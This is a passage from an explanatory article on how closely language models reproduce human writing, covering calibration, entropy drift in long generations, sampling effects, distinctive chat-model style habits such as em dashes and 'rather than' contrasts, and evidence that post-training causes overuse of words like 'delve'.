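Both properties nevertheless come from the same objective. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when a certain kind of correction can't reduce its cross-entropy. The correction depends on the model's confidence and makes all versions of its top answer more or less likely, much like rescaling "Dear". They then assume that pretraining has already made any such correction that is easy to learn. A correction should be easy to learn when the network can predict, before it produces the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

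In more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems first, they were no longer well calibrated, as the researchers had predicted, because a model can't easily anticipate the result of a long calculation. On school-level problems, the most common answer after this reasoning was almost always correct but made up only a modest share of the samples.

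They also compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version with preference training, which has a different objective. This is good evidence that training on cross-entropy removes simple errors in a model's probabilities. It is only indirect evidence about style, since a model's confidence in its answers about capital cities can be well calibrated even if it writes about them in an unusual way.

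### What the argument assumes

The mathematics concerns a model that minimises cross-entropy on new text from the same source as its training data. A model that minimised it on the training documents alone would memorise them and could only recite them. A model needs enough data to match the source in general, and according to Kalai and colleagues, an exact match would take a prohibitive amount. In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This should be less of a problem for style, because the training data contains millions of examples of how people open letters.

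A model also needs enough capacity to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. However much data it is trained on, it can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer is too far back.

The program must also sample at a temperature of 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. Changing the temperature can't fully correct a model whose probabilities are wrong. At a temperature of 2.5, the overconfident letter-writing model has a collision probability of 0.47, close to the human 0.46. But it opens with "Hi" 24% of the time instead of 30%, and with "Hello there" 14% of the time instead of 10%. Skobelev and colleagues prove that temperature never changes which options are more likely than others, so it can't fix two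 openings that a model ranks in the wrong order.

The argument also requires prompts that resemble the training text. If a prompt could never occur there, the data contain no right answer to match, and cross-entropy doesn't restrict the model's response. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small model on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aaabbb", then gave it impossible beginnings such as "abaa". It still balanced the numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases. Two other models, deliberately trained to balance impossible strings more or less often, had the same cross-entropy on ordinary strings but balanced the impossible ones at very different rates. The researchers also proved a version of this result for prompts that are possible but very rare. People ask chatbots for many things that hardly anyone had written down before, and the argument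 predicts little about the responses.

Finally, a model should be expected to reproduce its training distribution only if developers don't go on to train it on something else. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but applies it to example responses, so the model should move towards their style. Preference training changes the objective, and the model that scores best on the new one need not match anyone's writing.

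### Many styles instead of one blend

The model learns probabilities for what comes next given the text so far, so it should match how people continue that particular text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its articles are by authors who believe one set of statements, a third by authors who believe a different set, and a third by authors who believe both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without author labels, then sampled new articles from it.

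Of the network's new articles, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third, close to the equal thirds in the training data. If the network had blended its sources, almost every new article would have mixed the two sets of beliefs. Andreas could also identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article.

In the letter example, business letters and letters to friends are equally likely before the program samples the first word. If it samples "Dear", the chance of a business letter rises to 75%, because "Dear" is three times as common in business letters as in letters to friends. If it samples one of the other openings, the chance of a letter to a friend rises to 87.5%. Each further word makes the type of letter clearer, so a letter that starts out formal will mostly stay formal, and the writing varies more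 between letters than within them.

Real models don't fit this picture perfectly. Andreas gives the example of an early GPT-3 model that wrote about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then explained that she always used to make it for them. No single author with consistent beliefs would write that. But the general picture has held up well enough that researchers at Anthropic use it to explain chatbots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a base model has to simulate the people in it, including their writing styles. Developers can turn such a model into a rudimentary assistant just by formatting the prompt as a conversation with an assistant, for example by adding it after fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful. A model that then writes like a helpful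 assistant, and not like the average person on the web, still fits the argument, because a text of this kind would probably continue that way.

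## Do models that have only been pretrained reproduce it in practice?

Base models match human text fairly well when they predict the next token of text a person wrote. When they generate long texts themselves, small errors build up and the writing becomes less predictable than people's. Chatbot users rarely see this, because post-training and sampling settings usually make the output more predictable.

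### Confidence in short answers

The argument is easiest to test on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token and researchers can read off the probability of each option. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model's confidence on such questions was well calibrated, and that post-training made its calibration worse. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this happens even when accuracy improves, because developers optimise what they measure and mostly don't measure calibration.

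In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six newer open models. They used four-option questions from 57 subjects and sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands. In each band, they compared the average probability with the share of options that were correct. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, so 0 would be perfect.

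| Model | Base model | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, the gap grew from 6 points to 22, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. Most of the increase in the gap came from the training rather than the conversation format, since the chat models had a gap of 19 points even with the same plain prompt as the base models.

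The type of post-training matters too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares several ways of further training a small Qwen3 chat model on the same data. The model's original training had ended with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Supervised fine-tuning restored its calibration. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making its answers more accurate, but did not fix the underlying problem. The argument for reproduction predicts this, since only supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective.

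### Comparing a model's uncertainty with its loss

A paragraph has far too many possible versions for anyone to check each one's probability against how often people write it. Researchers can compare two averages instead. The first is the model's cross-entropy on human text, which measures how surprising people's writing is to the model. The second is the model's entropy, which is the average penalty it would receive on text that it generated itself:

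entropy = −Σ q(x) ln q(x)

A model has entropy calibration if its own text is, on average, as surprising to it as human text. A model that reproduced human writing perfectly would pass this test. Researchers can run the test without knowing the true entropy of human writing, because they can measure both levels of surprise.

The table applies the test to four models of the letter writers, whose own split is 60/30/10.

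| Model's proportions | Entropy | Cross-entropy on people's letters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Calibrated |
| 90/8/2 | 0.38 | 1.21 | Entropy too low |
| 40/30/30 | 1.09 | 1.03 | Entropy too high |
| One third each | 1.10 | 1.10 | Calibrated, but wrong |

The last row shows the test's main weakness. A model can pass it without matching anyone's writing, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

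Braverman and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2019 and found that the leading models of the time failed it. They raised e to the power of each average to express it as an effective number of choices. On human web text, OpenAI's GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words at each step, and this number rose to 61.2 on its own long texts. The number also rose for three other models, though for one of them only from 28.1 to 34.7.

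They also proved a limit on how large the gap can get. If a model's KL divergence from human text is at most ε nats per word, the texts are T words long and the vocabulary has M words, then

|cross-entropy − entropy per word| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the model's own penalties, after mixing in a tiny amount of random text so that no penalty is infinite. The limit grows quickly with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an ε of 0.01, it passes 10.8 nats, the entropy of picking every word completely at random, after about 50 words. The limit therefore allows a very accurate model to go badly wrong over a long text, but doesn't show that the model will, or in which direction. Researchers found the upward drift by experiment.

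### How small errors build up

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text from the training data, usually one written by a person. When it generates text, each token it samples becomes part of its input, so it has to continue from its own mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias, in which one error corrupts the text that every later prediction depends on.

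Errors that hardly affect a model's loss can have a large effect on the text it generates. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.1% at each step to tokens that no person would write there. This raises its cross-entropy by only 0.001 nats per token, but in a sample of 1,000 tokens, there is a 63% chance that at least one such token will appear. Once one appears, the text no longer resembles anything in the training data, so training has done little to determine how the model continues it. If its predictions become more spread out, more strange tokens are likely to follow.

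The training objective makes this sort of error hard to avoid. The loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that someone does write, so the model has to keep some probability on a huge number of rare tokens. Spreading a little too much probability over them raises the loss far less than ruling out one that appears.

### Do larger models drift less?

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested 19 later base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave each model the first 128 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 5,000 solutions to programming contests, and had it generate up to 1,024 tokens from each.

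The models' loss on human text stayed about constant or fell slightly from beginning to end. But the entropy of the text they generated rose as it got longer, in every model family and on all three datasets. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in larger models for code.

The researchers summarised the effect of size with a scaling exponent. If the exponent is b, a model ten times as large has 10^b times the calibration error, so an exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference. Across all the models, the exponent was about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. The newer families did somewhat better than the older ones:

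| | Wikipedia articles | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |
| Prediction from word frequencies | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

In the newer families, a tenfold increase in size removes about a quarter of the error for prose and more than half for code. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models improved because developers added a midtraining stage with better but less diverse data. They couldn't check this because only Pythia's developers had published their training details. If they are right, part of the improvement came from a narrower choice of text rather than a closer match to human writing in general.

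The newest of these models date from 2024, and those behind today's chatbots are far more capable. The trend may have changed since then.

### Why more data helps so little with prose

The predictions in the last row of the table come from a deliberately simple theory about rare words. In many collections of text, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. When α is close to 1, the distribution has a heavy tail, so rare words together make up a large share of the text. Cao and colleagues measured an α of 0.92 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for the code.

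They then imagined a model that learns only how often each word occurs in a sample of m words. It generates text normally until it produces a word that occurred only once in the sample. From then on the text is "derailed", and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount. If the chance of derailing is 1 in 10,000 at each step, about 10% of texts have derailed after 1,000 words and 39% after 5,000, so the average entropy across texts rises steadily at first.

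The chance of derailing depends on what share of the model's training text is words that occur only once. For large samples, this share is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training text. With an α of 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as much data cuts the share by more than half. With an α of 1.11, the exponent is about −0.10, and the researchers point out that cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. More text gives the model further examples of rare words, but it also adds new words that occur only once.

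Real models learn much more than word frequencies, so the theory has to assume that the frequencies of ideas and situations are as heavy-tailed as those of words. It also assumes that a derailed text becomes less predictable, though it could get stuck in a loop instead. The predictions came fairly close to the measured exponents, but with only three datasets this could be partly luck. Cao and colleagues say the link needs testing on more datasets.

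### What the extra variety looks like

Base models' higher entropy doesn't mean that they cover a wider range of human styles. Cao and colleagues sorted passages generated by Qwen2.5 14B by entropy. Those in the middle read like ordinary encyclopedia text. Those with the highest entropy were nonsense, including one that broke down into fragments of code and stray symbols. Those with the lowest included a long list of tropical storms and copies of articles from the training data. A base model can therefore be too repetitive in one text and too random in another, even though its average entropy is too high.

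This also helps reconcile these results with those of Nakkiran and colleagues on short answers and of Skobelev, Fithian and Han on collision probability. Errors have little time to build up in short answers. When base models reasoned at length about mathematics, their answers varied more than their accuracy warranted. This error is in the same direction as the drift in long texts, although Nakkiran and colleagues explain it differently.

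Skobelev and colleagues often found the opposite error in small models, which were too repetitive. Their measure depends mostly on common options, while entropy is very sensitive to rare ones. Suppose a model opens 63% of letters with "Dear", 27% with "Hi" and 5% with "Hello there", and spreads the remaining 5% over a thousand nonsense openings. Two of its letters open the same way with a probability of 0.47, compared with 0.46 for two human letters. But its entropy is 1.29, well above its cross-entropy of 0.97. The model both slightly exaggerates the most common choice and is too unpredictable.

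Over long texts, base models as a whole tend to produce too much variety, which is the opposite of what you would expect if next-token prediction made them collapse to an average. They don't perfectly reproduce human writing either, since much of the extra variety is text that nobody would write.

### What post-training and sampling settings change

Chat models can generate long, coherent texts even though their base models drift. Cao and colleagues found that post-training usually lowered a model's entropy but raised its loss on human text. In the largest chat models, entropy was below the loss, so their output was too predictable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) similarly describes base models as starting out with diverse output, which post-training sharply concentrates early in a response.

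Cao and colleagues interpret the higher loss as reduced diversity, because a model with a low loss has to give reasonable probabilities to everything people write. This is plausible, but the loss would also rise if post-training replaced one style with another that was equally varied. The results also weren't uniform, since post-training seemed to make entropy calibration worse in the Llama 3 family instead of better. The researchers suspect this was due to a fault in how the software split the text into tokens.

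Users can produce a similar trade-off without any training by changing the sampling settings. A low temperature makes the common letter openings even more common. Nucleus sampling (top-p) can remove the rarer ones. For example, keeping 90% of the probability turns the 60/30/10 split into 67/33/0. In this example the model had already learned the right proportions, so the sampling setting causes the error.

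Cutting off unlikely tokens removes much of the nonsense, but it also removes things that people do write. If the discarded tokens hold 10% of the probability at every step, and the model's probabilities are correct, the model can still produce only 35% of ten-token human passages (0.9¹⁰). Always taking the most likely token excludes even more. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) compares this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 1,250 tries. A typical sequence has about six tails, just as a typical human text has some unlikely words.

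In principle, one can correct the drift without giving up variety. Braverman and colleagues proved that adjusting the probabilities of whole texts, instead of single tokens, can calibrate a model's entropy without raising its loss. But this requires a sum over every possible text, which no computer can compute. Cao and colleagues proved that a faster method exists in theory. It makes a token less likely if it would make the following text too unpredictable, but it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

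Ahmed and Singh built a practical approximation that looks only a few tokens ahead. Its entropy followed the target closely, while the usual ways of cutting off unlikely tokens missed the target even after tuning. They also generated stories with each method and scored how much the stories overlapped in wording, with a higher score meaning more overlap. Their method scored 1.55, about the same as stories by people, while nucleus sampling scored 1.92. At a temperature of 1.5 the score was only 0.69, but nearly all of those stories were gibberish.

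## How does the writing of chat models differ from human writing?

On average, chat models write more densely than people and put more of the information in nouns. The base models that researchers have compared with them are closer to human averages. Chat models also differ a lot from one another. Some of their best-known habits have almost disappeared from models released in 2026, but other habits have replaced them.

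### Grammar and vocabulary

For a fair comparison, a person and a model should write the same kind of text on the same topic. To arrange this, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected human texts (academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, transcribed speech, and film or television scripts) and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked it for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage.

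They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. All six models gave usable continuations for 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. The researchers then counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how registers differ. The table shows four of these features.

| Feature | Invented example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
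|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Opening the letter, Maria smiled." | 5.3 times |
| Nominalisation, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "The completion of the repairs took a week." | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "They had a warm and sunny garden." | 1.9 times |
| Passive that doesn't mention who acted | "The window was broken." | about half |

The other chat models differed from human writing in the same direction on the first three features. All four models used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. This style doesn't match any one human register. Participial clauses are common in stories, while nominalisations and passives are common in academic prose. GPT-4o used many nominalisations but few passives in continuations of every kind of text.

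The Llama base models used participial clauses, nominalisations and passives at rates much closer to human rates. The larger Llama and GPT-4o models mostly showed the same patterns as the smaller ones. Post-training therefore seems to matter far more than a model's general ability, at least for Llama, the only family here with base models to compare.

On some features, the GPT-4o and Llama models differed from human writing in opposite directions. The two GPT-4o models used words like "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while the Llama models used them less often. The GPT-4o models also joined clauses with "and" (as in "It rained, and we stayed in") less often than people did, and the Llama models did so more often.

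Vocabulary shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in a novel but odd in a news report or academic article. The chat models also used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

A few extreme texts could produce these differences in averages. To see whether individual texts differed too, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the source of a text from its 66 features. With seven possible sources (people and the six models), it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it attributed only 4.2% of the models' texts to people. When it only had to distinguish people from a single model, its accuracy was typically 93% to 98%. A simpler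 classifier did about as well with chat models but reached only about 75% with the Llama base models, whose differences from people were subtler.

However, the classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, so we shouldn't expect a fixed set of marks to identify every model in every register. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček used the same method with many more models and also found a shift towards dense, informational prose, but its size varied a lot between models. The models were much worse at matching human style in Czech than in English.

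### Em dashes and lists of three

The em dash, the long dash that some writers use in place of a comma or colon, is probably the best-known sign of chatbot prose, but it is also one of the least reliable. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve chat models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. In a second version of each request, Freeburg asked for plain paragraphs without headings, lists or bold text, but didn't mention dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

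| Writer | Ordinary request | Plain paragraphs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Eight essays by people | 3.2 on average | |

The human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so one of them used em dashes more often than any model did on average. They were also published essays on different subjects from the models' essays, so 3.2 is a rough guide at best. The differences between models are more convincing because all the models wrote on the same topics. A reader who treated em dashes as proof of AI writing would have suspected some of the human essayists and missed Llama completely.

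Readers also often mention lists of three, such as "a fast, simple and reliable service", but there is less evidence for this mark. Biber's features don't include lists of three. GPT-4o's high rate of phrasal coordination is consistent with frequent use of them, because the last two items in each list count as a coordinated phrase. But pairs like "warm and sunny" also count, so the rate doesn't show how many lists of three GPT-4o wrote.

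### Saying what something is not

Another common complaint is that chatbots keep contrasting what something is with what it isn't, as in "The garden is a refuge, not a chore." In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) measured this habit in research papers about language technology. They gave three OpenAI models the title and abstract of each of 200 papers from 2019, before chatbots were common, and had the models write full papers from them. The table shows how often two forms of the contrast appeared per 1,000 words.

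| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" no more often than people did, while GPT-6 Sol used it 18 times as often. Three recent Claude models also used it more than the 2019 authors, but less than the two newer GPT models. The gap for "X, not Y" is probably even larger than the table shows, because most of the counting program's matches in a sample of 2019 papers weren't real contrasts.

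The researchers also had each model revise its papers in response to a critical review. GPT-6 Sol's rate of "rather than" fell slightly, to 1.84, but its rate of "X, not Y" rose to 1.77. A user who removes one form of the contrast may therefore get more of another.

A contrast can be useful, so a high rate isn't a fault in itself. If someone has replaced a slow computer's processor without success, it helps to tell them that the problem is not the processor but the disk. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the contrast only adds words. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *Not X, but When* to study the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". The construction was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent in answers by five commercial models as in a collection of human writing.

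The researchers judged 52.8% of the models' 307 uses of the contrast to be correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of people's 33 uses. Only 1.3% of the models' uses were wrong. The human percentage is imprecise because the sample is so small, and the people were answering different prompts. A Claude model assigned the labels, and the researchers then audited them. Even so, the results suggest that models use the contrast more often than people do, and that a larger share of their uses are unnecessary.

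### Each model has its own style

The linguist Karolina Rudnicka was comparing ChatGPT's essays with people's when she realised that she was comparing one writing style with many. In *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, published in Scientific American, she asks whether each chatbot has an idiolect, a person's own way of using language. She tested this with hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini.

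Her method, called Delta, comes from research into disputed authorship. It compares how often two sets of texts, A and B, use each of n common words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here zᵢ(A) is the number of standard deviations by which the frequency of word i in A lies above or below its average. A smaller Delta means a more similar style. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. A tenth of Gemini's texts had a distance of 0.84 from Gemini's texts and 1.45 from ChatGPT's.

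Each sample was part of the collection it was supposed to match, which makes the match look closer than it should. But the models also differed clearly in vocabulary. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the opposite. "High blood sugar" appeared 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's.

A larger test gave a similar result. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*, Mingjie Sun and other researchers trained a classifier to identify which of five models had produced a text. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers managed only 60% to 70% when choosing between two models, so a model's style can be distinctive without being obvious to a reader. Fast Company Middle East lists some of the words that distinguish the models, such as "utilize"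 for GPT-4o and "certainly" for DeepSeek.

Every person has favourite words and constructions too, so no individual writes like the average person. If models differed from people only in this way, some would use a given word or construction more than the average person and others would use it less. Their use of em dashes and of words like "barely" roughly fits this pattern. But individual quirks don't explain the habits that models from different companies share. All four chat models that Reinhart and colleagues tested used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people, and the chat models that Nieth and colleagues tested leaned towards longer words.

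### How much models adapt to the conversation

A model with its own style can still adjust to what it reads, as people do. When two people talk, their sentences tend to become more alike, which linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested for convergence in eight base models and eight chat models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

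They used dialogues from three sources: everyday conversations written by learners of English, film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR. A model read at least the first five turns and then took over one speaker's part. The researchers compared each reply with the turn just before it, and did the same for the reply in the original dialogue. One of their measures was similarity in length:

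similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. If one speaker uses 30 words and the other replies with 10, the similarity is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. They also measured how many of a reply's words were new, how many names it repeated, and how similar the two turns were in their use of common words such as pronouns and articles.

The models adapted to the previous turn, often more than people did. Each of sixteen models was compared with people on three sets of dialogues. In 30 of these 48 comparisons, the models' replies matched the previous turn's length significantly more closely than people's did, and in 38 they reused significantly more of its words. Chat models generally copied less than base models, which often brought them closer to people. Names were an exception, since chat models repeated them more than people did. Larger models were slightly closer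 to people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

So base models aren't closer to people in every respect. These base models copied the other speaker more than people do, while a faithful sampler would copy as much as people do. Reinhart and colleagues saw an extreme case of repetition in the smaller Llama 3 base model, which used the name "Deborah" 308 times in one text.

Blevins and colleagues' results are compatible with the evidence of a distinct chat style, because the studies measured different things. A chat model can write a short reply to a short message and still use too many nominalisations. Reinhart and colleagues gave chat models 500 words of human writing and explicitly asked them to match its style, but the models' grammar still differed from that of the human continuation. Some habits are much easier to change. Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer em dashes when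 Freeburg asked for plain paragraphs. Models may also adapt differently in real conversations, since none of the three sets of dialogues was spontaneous.

### What has changed in models released in 2026

The largest comparison that includes recent models comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. In *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the agency collected 10,000 articles that people had published before ChatGPT and had nine models write articles on the same topics. The researchers looked for "tells", which are words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as common in a model's articles as in the human ones.

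Some famous tells have become less common. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 88% fewer em dashes than the human writers, and it used a set of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. But it used contrasts such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often as they did. The researchers found around 3,700 tells in Astra's articles, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only 45% of the tells they found in the two models appeared in both, so a list of tells soon goes out of date.

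Model families also differ from each other, since 65% of the tells were unique to one family. Claude Opus 5 used comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro used words like "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as people did.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days after this study appeared, and Graphite's October update to *AI Tells* (2026) compares it with Opus 5. Opus 5.5 used 99% fewer em dashes than Opus 5, which had used them about as often as people do. It also used metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements less often, scoring about 1.6 times the human level, down from about 2.5 times for Opus 5. This score is less reliable than the word counts because Opus 5 assigned it.

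The number of tells fell by only 4% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, from 2,666 to 2,548. Opus 5.5 still used "this matters" 116 times as often as people did. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5.

A count of tells gives equal weight to small and large differences, so Graphite also compared how often each writer used every word. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the distance from human writing fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, where 0 would mean identical word frequencies. Astra's distance was 8% greater than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So not all newer models are moving towards human writing, even though the most notorious habits have faded in both families. Franzen also notes that every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it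 to write like a person. The results describe the models' default style for articles, and users who ask for something else may get a different style.

The newest models still differ from people in their grammar. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied casual chats, coding sessions and essays from nine models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and two Chinese models, and counted features that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did. They also more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a person or animal, as in "The budget refuses to stretch."

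In conversation, most of the models also stacked more nouns, as in "office chair repair kit", and more often left out an optional "that", as in "the car she bought". Grammatically related words tended to be further apart too. For example, in "The letter from my aunt in Leeds arrived", five words separate "letter" from its verb.

Some of the human texts were better matches than others. For casual chat, the researchers used film and television subtitles, which are not much like a conversation with an assistant. The essays are a better comparison because people and models were given the same seven assignments. But the people were American school students, and nobody asked the models to write like students, so some of the difference may reflect age and education.

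The researchers therefore added a comparison that didn't need human writers. They translated each of a model's sentences into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. If the paraphrase was simpler, the model had used a difficult construction when an easier one was available. For nearly all the recent models, the originals had more rare word combinations than the paraphrases. This evidence is weakened by the tendency of translation software to replace unusual wording in anyone's writing, so the method is more useful for comparing models with one another. Among three versions of Olmo 3, the differences were smallest in the base model, larger in the chat model, and largest in a version trained to reason before answering.

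Clark and colleagues also found signs of improvement. Opus 5.5 had fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across their measures and settings, and the difference was clear in eight of those 19.

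## Where do the favoured words and constructions come from?

Post-training probably causes most of the overuse of words like "delve" and constructions like "not X, but Y". The part of post-training responsible is harder to identify, because example responses, human raters and automatic scoring can all push a model towards the same words.

### The possible causes

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first looked for words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, skipping those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron". Of the first 50 words that remained, they kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more often than people did in abstracts. "Delves" had risen from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words.

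The table lists their main possible explanations of why chatbots overuse these words, and what we would expect to see if each were correct. Several could be correct at once.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The words are common in the training text, and base models use them as often as chat models |
| Fine-tuning data | The words are common in the example responses, and models use them more after supervised fine-tuning |
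| Architecture or algorithms | Base and chat models with the same design both overuse the words |
| The prompt | Models overuse the words only in some kinds of writing, such as science |
| Human feedback | Raters prefer responses with the words, and models use them more after preference training |

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Juzek and Ward searched other large collections of text, including news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. The 21 words were far more common in ChatGPT's writing than in any of these collections. Juzek and Ward also measured how well Llama 2 predicted different abstracts. The base model predicted ChatGPT's abstracts about as well as people's, while the chat model predicted ChatGPT's clearly better. The two models share an architecture, so the difference suggests that the preference for these words comes from post-training, although ChatGPT's abstracts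 also differ from people's in other ways.

Juzek and Ward's first test of human feedback was inconclusive. They showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one with the words and one without. The raters tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, and had no clear preference in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had instructed ChatGPT to work the words in, which may have made those abstracts worse.

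### A base model, a chat model and 400 raters

A year later, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They cut 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half and had both models continue the first half of each. Each model wrote over two million words. Both started from the same abstracts, so the topic can't explain the differences between their outputs.

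"Nuanced" rose the most, by 8,342%, from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the chat model. The base model can have used it only once or twice, so the exact percentage means little. The evidence for "underscore" is stronger, because the base model used it about 10 times and the chat model about 270 times. A few words are on the list by accident, such as "radar", which is there because some of the abstracts were about radar and only the chat model kept mentioning it. But the chat model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the original authors did.

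This is good evidence that post-training increased the use of these words, but it doesn't show that human feedback was the cause. Meta also trained the chat model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), and trained it to be safe and to use software tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other kinds of training is known to cause overuse. However, supervised fine-tuning directly teaches a model to use the words in its examples, so it remains a serious candidate.

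They therefore tested whether people prefer text with these words. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, and discarded any with "delve" or other notorious words. They scored the remaining versions by how many words from their list each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one of similar length. They recruited 400 raters from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries where many people speak English. The raters chose the higher-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

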